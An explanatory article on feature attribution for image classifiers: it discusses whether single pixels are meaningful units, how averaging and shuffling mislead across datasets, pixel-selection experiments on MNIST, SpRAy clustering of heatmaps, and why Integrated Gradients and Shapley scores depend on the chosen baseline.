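# What counts as a feature in models that work on raw pixels, and why scores for single pixels are ill-posed

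## From columns in a table to pixels in an image

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a machine-learning model did with one particular input. These methods give each feature of the input a score, which should measure how much that feature contributed to the model's output. A bank could use the scores to see which entries in a loan application pushed a credit model towards refusal, and a doctor could use them to see which part of an eye photograph led a diagnostic model to report disease. In the loan application, the features are clearly the entries on the form. The diagnostic model receives only the colour values of pixels, and researchers disagree about whether a single pixel can contribute anything to the output.

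### The linear model

The idea is at its clearest in a linear model on a table. Suppose that each row describes a flat, with one column for the floor area in square metres and one for the age of the building in years. The model predicts the price as 40,000 euros, plus 3,000 for every square metre, minus 1,000 for every year. A flat of 70 square metres in a 20-year-old building comes out at 230,000 euros. The area contributed 210,000, the age took away 20,000, and the constant makes up the rest. In general form the model is

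$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the value in column $j$, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is the constant. The contribution of column $j$ is $w_j x_j$, weight times value. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a blog post on carrying this practice over to neural networks, points out that the products add up to the prediction less the constant, so they account for all of it.

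An extra square metre adds 3,000 euros whatever the age of the building, so nobody has to decide which other values to hold fixed when judging the effect of area. The column for floor area also holds a floor area in every row, so its weight means the same thing throughout the table.

In a linear model, small and large changes also give consistent results. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) distinguishes a feature's relative contribution, the effect of a slight change per unit of change, from its net contribution, the effect of setting it to zero. For a linear model these are $w_j$ and $w_j x_j$, so either can be worked out from the other.

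Even here, we implicitly assume that zero stands for absence. If the table gave the year of construction instead of the age, the model could make identical predictions with a different constant and a weight of plus 1,000 per year, but the construction year of a building from 2006 would then "contribute" 2,006,000 euros. Measuring every value from a reference flat changes the contribution to $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, which removes the absurdity and makes the convention explicit. The reference input $x'$ is called the baseline. A separate problem is that correlated columns can leave a model with strange weights that still predict well. Neither problem is serious in a table with two columns and an obvious reference flat.

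### What an image classifier receives

A photograph also reaches a model as a row of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 50,176 pixels and 150,528 numbers. Each number is one input variable. "Feature" is a looser term for whatever an explanation treats as one thing that can matter. The unit of explanation is the kind of thing that gets a score, which may be a pixel, a region, a frequency band, or something the network has learned.

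The first layer of a convolutional network slides a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under a filter by the weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. This produces a new grid for each filter, with large entries wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to those grids in the same way. Since the grids usually shrink from layer to layer, an entry in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) describes how one such network detects edges in its early layers and more complex shapes and parts of objects in its later ones. The network finally produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns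 the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches. It turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a new list of numbers through weighted sums and adds a code for the patch's position in the image. In the layers that follow, an operation called attention mixes a share of every other patch's list into each patch's list, and the network computes the size of each share from the lists themselves. Any patch can therefore affect how the network processes any other, starting with the first of these layers.

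In both designs the first step adds pixels together, and the nonlinear steps make the effect of one pixel depend on the rest. For example, suppose a unit computes $\max(0, l - r)$, where $l$ is the brightness of one pixel and $r$ that of its neighbour to the right. With $l = 200$ and $r = 50$ the output is 150, and adding 40 to both leaves it unchanged. With $l = 30$ and $r = 50$ the output is zero and a small change to $l$ has no effect, so how much $l$ matters can't be determined without knowing $r$.

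### Two simple ways to score a pixel

For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, an attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ represents the contribution of $x_i$. A saliency map is an attribution over pixels, drawn as a heatmap. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, divides the many methods for making these maps into those that compute a gradient and those that alter parts of the image.

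Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew gradient maps for a network that they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, from the ImageNet collection. They started from the linear model, in which the size of a weight gives the importance of the pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ one can replace it with its tangent:

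$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$, and $w$ holds one derivative per input variable. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Each pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest in absolute value as the pixel's score. A high score means that a slight change to the pixel would change the logit a lot.

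The gradient describes the effect of changing the image, which need not explain the output that the network actually gave. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. The gradient shows what would make the image more or less like a car, whereas the basic question was what makes it a car.

Unofficial Google Data Science describes a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat" with probability 0.999961. In a linear model, gradient times pixel value, summed over all pixels, would equal the score minus the constant. Here the sum was only 0.000046, and the map highlighted pixels under a bridge that seemed unrelated to the boat. When the researchers darkened the photograph in steps, the probability barely changed until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original. The softmax causes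 much of the shortfall, because the derivative of a probability $p$ carries the factor $p(1-p)$, here about 0.00004. Simonyan and colleagues avoided that factor by differentiating the logit, but units inside a network can level off in the same way, and using the logit does not fix that.

The alternative is to replace the pixel's three colour values with a filler, run the model again, note how far the class score falls, then restore the pixel and move on to the next. A complete map of a 224 by 224 image takes 50,177 runs, one for each pixel and one for the untouched image. The filler is also a choice. Mucsányi and colleagues mention black, grey, pink, or whatever an inpainting program supplies from the surroundings. In a linear model, a zero score for a zero value is correct. But when an image network is tested with black as the filler, every black pixel of a black camera scores exactly zero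 because replacing it changes nothing, even though those pixels very likely helped the network recognise the camera.

The two methods can also contradict each other. For the function $\min(x, 5)$ at $x = 8$, the gradient is 0, but setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 5. Later methods, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, address the same difficulty in more elaborate ways. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a line from the baseline to the image, and Shapley values average a pixel's contribution over all orders of adding the pixels.

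### Five meanings of "feature"

Part of the disagreement over pixels is about the word "feature". For a statistician with a table, a feature is a column, such as floor area. Work on images often keeps this usage and treats each pixel value as a feature, and Molnar's chapter accordingly treats pixel attribution as feature attribution applied to images. The software processes a row of numbers either way. But a pixel position lacks the fixed meaning of a column, because the same position can show part of an ear in one photograph and part of the sky in the next.

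Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" far more broadly, for any function from the input to a real number. On this definition, how furry an image is counts as a feature, and so do the red value of one pixel and a weighted sum over ten thousand pixels that no person would pick out. The definition is broad enough to cover patterns that classifiers use but people do not notice. Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so slightly that people still saw the original class, but an ordinary classifier assigned another one. They then relabelled the images with that other class and trained a new classifier only on them. It reached good accuracy on ordinary test images, so it must have relied on functions of the image that predict the class and that people do not notice.

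In everyday speech, a feature is a property that people can name, such as floppy ears or yellow eyes. People can define these properties without a network, but the experiment just described gives reason to doubt that a list of them would cover everything a classifier relies on.

Finally, in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of networks, a feature is something represented inside the network. Usage varies even there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four candidates:

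- single neurons;
- directions in the space of a layer's activations, which are the numbers that the layer puts out;
- entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites those activations as a sum of a few learned items;
- components of a circuit, the part of a network that produces some behaviour.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the internal component that carries a representation and sometimes for the thing in the input that it represents. "Curve feature" can mean a neuron or a curve. Two recent papers differ in this way. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a feature as a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a structure in activation space that predicts a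 concept and is causally relevant to it. A network may also represent things that people cannot name. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point for text models, arguing that training rewards whatever distinctions improve the score and that not all of them will match human concepts.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the image, so a pixel value, furriness and the activation of a neuron are all features. The disagreement is over which of these functions an explanation should score.

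### Whether the pixel is a proper unit

Montavon and colleagues define an explanation as the collection of features of an interpretable domain that contributed to a decision. A domain is interpretable if people can make sense of it. Images, as arrays of pixels, qualify because people can look at them, and texts because people can read them, but abstract vector spaces do not. This definition comes close to making single pixels count as features. But people look at the whole array, and a pixel on its own, unlike most words, is only a dab of colour. The definition therefore supports presenting an explanation as a picture better than it supports scoring pixels one by one. Montavon and colleagues also allow explanations as coarse as regions and as fine as single colour components, and they get coarser scores by adding up finer ones, for instance over the box that contains an object and over everything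 outside it.

Olah and colleagues doubt that single pixels should be the primary unit. They argue that a pixel's meaning is entangled with that of other pixels, is not robust to simple changes of brightness or contrast, and is far removed from concepts such as the class. The toy unit with two neighbouring pixels is a small example of the entanglement. Brightening a photo of a Labrador changes nearly all of the 150,528 input variables, but the photo still shows a Labrador. These two objections concern the relation between pixels and what the network computes, so experiments can provide evidence about them. The third objection, distance from concepts, concerns the reader, who might learn very little from even a perfectly correct score for one pixel. Olah and colleagues prefer to score what the network has detected in its hidden layers.

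Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, go further and write that in perception tasks pixels are "never influential by themselves", because the information almost always lies in edges, textures or frequencies. This is too strong if taken literally, since changing one pixel can shift the output a little, and a gradient map records that shift. The defensible reading is that a single pixel carries almost no information about the class on its own, which Xu and colleagues assume rather than show. Their own method still gives every pixel a score, along with the scale, from coarse outline to fine texture, at which the evidence entered. This is consistent with their premise if a pixel's score is read only as marking a location. A bright patch on the map then shows where the evidence is, but not what it is.

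Simonyan and colleagues also used their early saliency maps to locate objects. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object's colours and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background. A segmentation program then extended both samples to pixels of similar colour, and they drew a box around the resulting object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained with location labels. This is respectable for a network trained without such labels, and it is fair evidence that high-saliency pixels tend to fall on objects. But it hardly tests the score of any single pixel, because the segmentation could still find the object when many of the scores were wrong.

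In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". They ask whether these should be raw features, derived features that mean something to the user (such as "chair" for a collection of pixels), or whole examples. The answer may depend on the user's expertise, since a clinician can group autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases. Doshi-Velez and Kim present these ideas as hypotheses. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) later tested some of them in controlled experiments, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, and found that introducing newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeating variables did. The choice of chunks therefore has measurable effects, though the experiments did not compare pixels with regions.

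Defending the pixel as a unit of explanation, rather than just a grid for drawing the map, requires showing that the model and the image alone determine its score, so that the score does not vary widely with the filler colour or the choice of method. The scores within a region must also add up to the region's effect, or the pooling that Montavon and colleagues recommend has no basis. Even then, only studies with people can show whether readers of the map come to believe true things about the model.

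Critics of single-pixel scores need more than the objection that pixels interact, because ears and snouts interact too. They need a replacement that does better on the same tests, and every candidate involves choices of its own. Mucsányi and colleagues list square patches, superpixels (patches of neighbouring, similar pixels), object outlines and attributes such as "cute". They generally prefer features that together cover the whole image, but "cute" doesn't correspond to any particular set of pixels. Williams and colleagues question whether the inside of a network has a single correct decomposition into units, since sparse autoencoders produce finer or coarser sets of features depending on the experimenter's settings. *Saliency Maps* points out a problem shared by all these units, which is that nobody has the true explanation for an ordinary network and an ordinary photograph to compare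 the scores with.

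## A pixel location across a dataset and a pixel in a single image

A pixel's importance can mean the importance of a position in the grid, say column 100 and row 80, across all the images in a dataset, or of the value at that position in one image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of attribution global and the second local. In a table, the two are closely related because a column means the same thing in every row, so its importance can summarise its contributions to the rows. Summarising images in the same way assumes that position (100, 80) is the same feature in every image.

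Suppose two photographs show the same cat in front of the same plain wall, but the cat sits 100 pixels further to the right in the second. Position (100, 80) falls on the tip of an ear in the first photograph and on the wall in the second, where the ear tip is at (200, 80). Suppose also that a classifier gives both photographs the same logit for "cat", and that a reliable attribution gives the ear tip a score of 0.2 both times. Position (100, 80) then scores 0.2 in the first photograph and 0 in the second, while (200, 80) scores 0 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Each position averages 0.1, which is wrong for both photographs. The classifier is using the same evidence, an ear of a certain shape, at a different location in each photograph.

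### Averaging maps and shuffling locations

The obvious way to get from single images to a dataset is to average the saliency maps. Let $s(p)$ be the map for a cat at some reference position, and let $\pi(t)$ be the share of photographs in which the cat is displaced from there by $t$. If the map simply moves with the cat, the average score at location $p$ is

$$\bar a(p) = \sum_t \pi(t)\, s(p - t)$$

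This is the cat's own map averaged over all the positions where photographers place cats. Once those positions vary by more than the width of an ear, the ears and whiskers blur into a single patch whose shape mostly follows $\pi$. Differences in size and pose blur it further. People tend to center their subject, so the average map tends to be bright in the middle.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, illustrate this with photographs of ships. Their network relied on the wheelhouse in some photographs and on the sails or the bow in others. The average of the heatmaps highlights the centre of the image. This average is correct about locations across the dataset, but many otherwise dissimilar classifiers would give the same result on the same photographs.

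Shuffling, also called permutation importance, is a common alternative for tables. An analyst randomly reassigns one column's values among the rows and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. The same code works for pixel locations, but the results can be badly misleading. Take a model that labels a greyscale photograph "day" if the average of its 50,176 pixel values exceeds 120, and "night" otherwise. Shuffling one location changes a photograph's average by at most 255/50,176, or about 0.005 grey levels, so the label can change only if the average was already within that distance of the threshold. An ordinary test set will usually contain no such photograph, so every location scores zero even though the model uses every pixel equally.

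If the analyst instead shuffles every location, each independently of the others, every photograph becomes a mixture of pixels from across the dataset, and its average falls within a grey level or two of the dataset average. Unless the dataset average is very close to 120, the model gives all the photographs the same label, and if half of them show daytime, its accuracy drops to 50%. The 50,176 separate scores sum to zero, even though the pixels together fully determine the model's output.

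Shuffling fails in this example because tens of thousands of pixels carry the same information, and the rest make up for the loss of any one. The blurring of averages isn't the cause, since no object moves around. Correlated columns in a table mask each other in the same way, but seldom on this scale. A shuffling score of zero therefore can't show that a model ignores a location.

### How networks treat position

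The linear model for flat prices had a separate weight for each column, but a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so it has no separate weight for position (100, 80). If the cat moves one pixel to the right, the filters' responses in the first layer move with it. Later layers usually keep only some of the positions, so their responses move exactly with the cat only for certain shifts. The match also breaks down near the borders, where the network pads the image with artificial values. Many networks end by averaging each grid of responses over all positions, which discards most of the remaining information about location. Some older designs instead connect each position in the last grid to the output through its own weight, so they can treat an ear on the left differently from an ear on the right.

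A vision transformer also applies the same weights to every patch, but each patch has a different position code, which many designs learn during training. Moving the cat by 16 pixels puts the same content into patches with other codes. If the cat moves by five pixels, the patch boundaries cut the ear at different points, so the numbers within each patch change as well. The design therefore does not guarantee that the network treats a cat on the left the same as a cat on the right. The network has to learn this from training images with cats in many places, and how well it does so has to be tested for each model.

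Neither design prevents a network from using location when location helps. If blue at the top of the frame predicts a class in the training photographs, the network can learn that too.

### One set of pixels for every image

Some researchers treat pixel locations as features, and this works well on suitable images. In *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction*, Abid, Balin and Zou (2019) looked for a small set of inputs from which a network can reconstruct all the others. One of their datasets was MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 locations. The method picks $k$ of these locations once and uses them for every image.

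Its selector layer has $k$ units. During training, each unit puts out a weighted mixture of all 784 pixel values, with weights

$$m_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log \alpha_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_{i} \exp\big((\log \alpha_i + g_i)/T\big)}$$

where the numbers $\alpha_j$ are learned, $g_j$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. At a high temperature the unit blends many pixels, so the training procedure can try out combinations. Abid and colleagues lowered $T$ from 10 to 0.01, and by the end nearly all the weight of each unit rested on one pixel. With 20 pixels, the reconstructions generally showed the right digit and even kept some details of style, such as the swirl in a 2.

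With 50 pixels, a classifier made of randomised decision trees reached 90.6% accuracy. With 50 weighted sums over all the pixels, which Abid and colleagues computed by principal component analysis, it reached 92.5%. Restricting the classifier to individual pixel locations therefore lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Donà and Gallinari (2021), in *Differentiable Feature Selection, a Reparameterization Approach*, compared this method with masks that mark each location as kept or dropped. Their own masks take account of correlations, so that the method can avoid keeping several pixels that carry the same information. One version learns the mask's parameters directly and another generates them with a second network. For every mask, Donà and Gallinari trained a convolutional classifier five times on the pixels it kept. These are the test errors on MNIST:

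| Selector | 20 pixels, mean (best run) | 50 pixels, mean (best run) |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete autoencoder | 31.64% (24.4%) | 6.65% (5.45%) |
| Mask without correlations | 28.26% (21.58%) | 5.33% (4.17%) |
| Correlated mask, learned directly | 24.74% (12.15%) | 4.67% (3.32%) |
| Correlated mask, generated by a network | 25.07% (19.23%) | 6.45% (2.84%) |

The mean errors do not fully support Donà and Gallinari's conclusion that both correlated versions consistently beat the alternatives, since at 50 pixels the generated mask does worse than the mask without correlations. The variation between runs is also large. At 20 pixels, the best run with the directly learned mask made half as many errors as the average run, so chance differences between training runs mattered at least as much as the choice of selector. It is much safer to conclude that fifty fixed locations, about 6% of the image, are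 enough for an error near 5% than to rank the methods.

It is less clear that those particular fifty pixels matter. Abid and colleagues found that the three pixels with the highest $\alpha_j$ in each selector unit lay close together, as expected if neighbouring pixels in a handwritten stroke can replace each other. Donà and Gallinari found that two methods that don't model correlations hardly selected among pixels at all and spread a low probability over the whole centre of the image. A selected pixel is better understood as a representative of its neighbourhood, since an unselected neighbour may be just as informative.

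These studies also have a different purpose from explaining a model. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish model-centric attribution, which concerns what a specific model uses, from data-centric attribution, which concerns how informative the features are regardless of the model. The selectors are data-centric because the researchers train new classifiers on the chosen pixels. A classifier given all 784 pixels may rely on quite different ones.

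### Choosing pixels image by image

If the informative locations differ between images, a method that adapts its choice to each image should need fewer pixels. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Covert, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a system that starts from a blank image and reveals one pixel at a time. One network, the policy, uses the values revealed so far to choose the next location, and another uses them to predict the class. Covert and colleagues trained the two together to make the prediction after each new pixel as good as possible. They prove that with perfect training, the policy would always choose the pixel with the greatest conditional mutual information, the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the class given what is already visible.

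The policy picks the same first location for every image because it hasn't seen any pixels yet. After that, its choices can differ between images. If the first few pixels leave 0 and 8 as the likely digits, a pixel in the middle of the image is worth revealing, because an 8 usually has ink there and a 0 does not. The same pixel would be of little use for telling a 1 from a 7.

This system reached nearly 90% accuracy on MNIST with ten pixels, roughly 10% higher than the best of the other methods. The other methods included a concrete autoencoder trained with the class labels, a ranking by shuffling, and averages of Integrated Gradients scores over the dataset. This comparison is more informative than comparing the ten pixels with the errors in the table above, because the concrete autoencoder there selected pixels for reconstruction without using labels.

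The advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Covert and colleagues divided each photograph into 64 patches and revealed whole patches. Their system was slightly less accurate than the alternatives with very few patches and significantly more accurate with 6 to 20. Adaptive selection also makes classification harder, because the classifier must handle a different set of inputs each time. In six experiments on tabular data, older adaptive methods often did worse than a good fixed selection, although the new method performed best in all six.

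The same tables provide a test of averaging without moving objects. Covert and colleagues ranked the columns by their average per-prediction scores, once using Integrated Gradients and once using DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline. One of these two rankings came last among the five fixed selections on every dataset. The average of per-prediction scores can therefore be a poor guide to which features a classifier needs, even when each feature keeps its meaning.

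### Images in which a location keeps its meaning

Abid and colleagues justify using MNIST on the grounds that its objects are centred, so one can meaningfully treat each of the 784 pixels as a separate feature. Medical researchers go further with brain scans, using software to shift, rotate and warp each scan until its anatomy matches a common template. A given position then falls on roughly the same structure in every patient. In the climate data that Donà and Gallinari used, the value of each pixel is how far the temperature at one place on the Earth's surface deviates from that of a reference period, so choosing a hundred pixels amounts to choosing where to put a hundred sensors.

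Aligning the images in a dataset matches the inputs of one example to those of the next, as the columns of a table already do. Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, observe that tabular data come with their features defined, whereas for images somebody has to define them. Whoever aligns the images does much of this by deciding what should count as the same place, and that decision can change what the images show. If a disease shrinks part of the brain, for example, warping that part to the size of the template hides the shrinkage unless the researchers record how far they stretched it.

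Centring the objects in images aligns them only weakly. COIL-20, another dataset that Abid and colleagues used, contains centred photographs of 20 objects, with each object shown from 72 angles. Fifty weighted sums over all the pixels gave 99.6% accuracy, but the fifty locations chosen by the concrete autoencoder gave 58.6%, and the best of the other selectors gave 64.2%. On MNIST the corresponding gap was under two percentage points. Rotation is a plausible reason for the larger gap on COIL-20, since a location that shows the handle of a cup at one angle can show the background at another, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

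Even perfect alignment does not remove the redundancy between pixels. The day-and-night model doesn't need aligned images, and shuffling still fails on it. When brain scans are well aligned, an average map becomes readable because a bright patch falls on a particular structure, but shuffling one position at a time can still give every position a score of zero.

### From single images to the dataset

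To summarise a model's behaviour on ordinary photographs, we have to start from single images and group what they have in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks all the heatmaps to the same small size and sorts them into clusters. They make the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

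Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, spell out the clustering step. Each heatmap $h_i$ becomes a point in a graph, with links to its nearest neighbours, and a link can have the strength

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these strengths indicate how many well-separated groups the graph contains: a large jump between successive eigenvalues is the sign to look for. The corresponding eigenvectors give each heatmap a short list of coordinates for an ordinary clustering program. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) projects these coordinates onto a plane, so that people can inspect the groups by eye.

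The formula compares heatmaps location by location. If two heatmaps each have one bright spot and the spots do not overlap, then $\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 = \lVert h_i\rVert^2 + \lVert h_j\rVert^2$, wherever the spots are and whatever lies under them. Two heatmaps that highlight the same watermark in opposite corners are therefore as dissimilar as one that highlights a watermark and one that highlights an ear elsewhere, if the spots are equally bright. Shrinking the heatmaps removes the effect of small displacements but not of large ones.

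In the published results, SpRAy found four clusters for a classifier that recognised many horse photographs by a source tag. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and similar surroundings, and the tag accounted for the other two, one for portrait and one for landscape photographs. A person who looks at both tag clusters will soon see that they show the same thing. But a mark that can appear anywhere might not form a distinct cluster.

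Comparing locations across a dataset helps when an artefact stays in one place. Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the border of the image, where padding had been added to make the photographs square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly a uniform blue. They had missed the network's use of the padding when they went through the heatmaps by hand, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

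Delzer and Bender recommend clustering attributions from deeper layers, where different concepts are more likely to occupy different channels even if they overlap in the image. The clustering then compares images by learned features instead of pixel locations. They used SpRAy to sort images into groups for retraining, and report that it worked poorly when the features were complex or when one group was very small.

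Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, keep the pixel scores but compare them across images by named part instead of by location. A segmentation model outlines the parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". They average the saliency scores of the pixels in each part, so that positive and negative scores cancel out, and then take the absolute value. They collect the results by part name over many images, so an eye counts towards "eyes" whether it is on the left or the right.

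Hinns and Martens tested the method on horses and zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra training photographs. Once at least 15% of these had the mark, "watermark" stood out clearly in the rankings. The model's accuracy on test images with and without the mark remained fairly stable until the share passed 25%. Beyond that point, the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy between the two sets of test images grew from 3.6% to 50%, where the model was using only the watermark. The ranking was therefore an early sign that the model used the mark, but a poor measure of how much the model depended on it.

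The results also depend on the segmentation and on the list of parts. One of the two ways of combining images ranks a part last for any image in which the segmentation model fails to find it, so parts that are easy to detect rise in the overall ranking. Hinns and Martens warn that agreement between different saliency methods can be misleading for this reason. For an earlier experiment on Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras, they had asked ChatGPT for twelve parts characteristic of each class and edited them by hand. For the watermark test they replaced "neck" with "watermark", so they had already named the artefact that the method was meant to find. SpRAy found the blue padding without anyone having thought of it beforehand.

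## Why a score cannot be divided among pixels in only one way

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 7 for "cat" and a black image a score of 0, and somebody wants to divide the 7-point difference among the photograph's 50,176 pixels. Completeness, the requirement that the pixel scores add up to this difference, is a single equation with 50,176 unknowns. Giving all 7 points to the top left pixel satisfies it, and so does giving every pixel an equal share. A method that returns a single map of pixel scores has to add other requirements, and the map depends on which ones it adds.

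In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave three conditions for a problem to be well-posed: a solution exists, there is only one, and it varies continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed. In pixel attribution, the solution is the list of scores, and the data include at least the model and the image. Much of the dispute is over whether the data also include a baseline or the person who wants the explanation has to supply one.

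### Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the Integrated Gradients score of input variable $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the picture changes gradually from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$. The derivative measures how sensitive the output is to variable $i$ at each stage, and the factor in front is the total change in that variable. Multiplying the two and summing over all variables gives the rate at which the output changes with $\alpha$, so the integral of this sum is $F(x) - F(x')$, as completeness requires. In practice, 20 to 300 gradients are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

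The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ variables, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the variables in $S$ keep their values from the image. The score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when variable $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Within any one ordering the changes add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the scores, which average these changes over all orderings, are complete too. Computing them exactly is infeasible for a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that with 10,000 input variables even one ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network. SHAP, a widely used method based on this formula, therefore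 relies on sampling and other approximations.

### Whether a solution exists

If completeness is the only requirement, a score can be divided among pixels in many ways. Problems arise when a method needs something the model does not provide, or when people want several properties at once.

Integrated Gradients needs a gradient along the line from the baseline to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the model is differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of ordinary networks. But a line has zero volume in the space of images, so a model can meet this assumption and still have no gradient anywhere on the line. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) therefore point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the original statement of completeness is false in general, and they use a version with stronger conditions.

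A small example is $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ for two white pixels, $(1, 1)$, with a black baseline. The line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along the kink at $x_1 = x_2$, where $F$ has no gradient. Software still returns one because it usually sets the slope of $\max(0, z)$ at $z = 0$ to zero. If the network computes the maximum as $x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, pixel 1 receives the entire score. If it computes $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, pixel 2 receives it. The two networks give the same output for every image, but their maps are opposites. Sundararajan and colleagues had already made identical scores for such networks a basic requirement, which they call implementation invariance. Exact ties are unusual in a textured part of a photograph but common in an overexposed white patch.

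A more serious conflict is between completeness and a property called weak dependence. A network built from weighted sums and $\max(0,z)$ units divides the space of images into pieces and is exactly linear on each piece. Weak dependence means that two images in the same piece get the same scores, which one might want because the network applies the same weights to both. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) discusses this property and an earlier proof by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret that it is in general incompatible with completeness. When completeness means that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ for a fixed baseline $x'$, the two properties conflict because the output usually varies within a piece, so the scores must vary too.

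Take $F = 2x_2 + 4\max(0, x_1 - 0.4)$, with a black baseline. At both $(0.6, 0.6)$ and $(1, 1)$, the weights are 4 for pixel 1 and 2 for pixel 2. Integrated Gradients gives $(0.8, 1.2)$ for the first image and $(2.4, 2.0)$ for the second, so the more important pixel changes from pixel 2 to pixel 1. These scores correctly account for each pixel's contribution to the output, since pixel 1 adds nothing until its brightness passes 0.4, and they mislead only a reader who mistakes them for the weights.

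Akhtar and Jalwana propose avoiding the conflict by taking the baseline from the same linear piece as the image. Integrated Gradients then reduces to weight times distance from the baseline, as in a linear model. They look for a baseline that differs from the image by at least a minimum amount in every pixel but gives nearly the same output, so by completeness the scores add up to nearly zero. Such a map can show how the network weighs the pixels for inputs near this image, but it no longer accounts for the cat's 7 points.

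### An edge between two pixels

Hadamard's second condition, uniqueness, is harder to satisfy. Let $F = |x_1 - x_2|$ be an edge detector for two neighbouring pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. For the image $(1, 0)$, white next to black, the output is 1.

With a black baseline, pixel 2 has the same value in the baseline and in the image. Its distance is zero, so its score is zero and pixel 1 gets the full point. With a white baseline, pixel 1 does not change, and pixel 2 gets the point. With a mid-grey baseline, $(0.5, 0.5)$, both pixels travel half the range. The derivative is 1 for pixel 1 and $-1$ for pixel 2 all along the line, so the scores are $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and $-0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$. In general a uniform baseline of brightness $g$ gives

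$$(\mathrm{IG}_1, \mathrm{IG}_2) = (1 - g,\; g)$$

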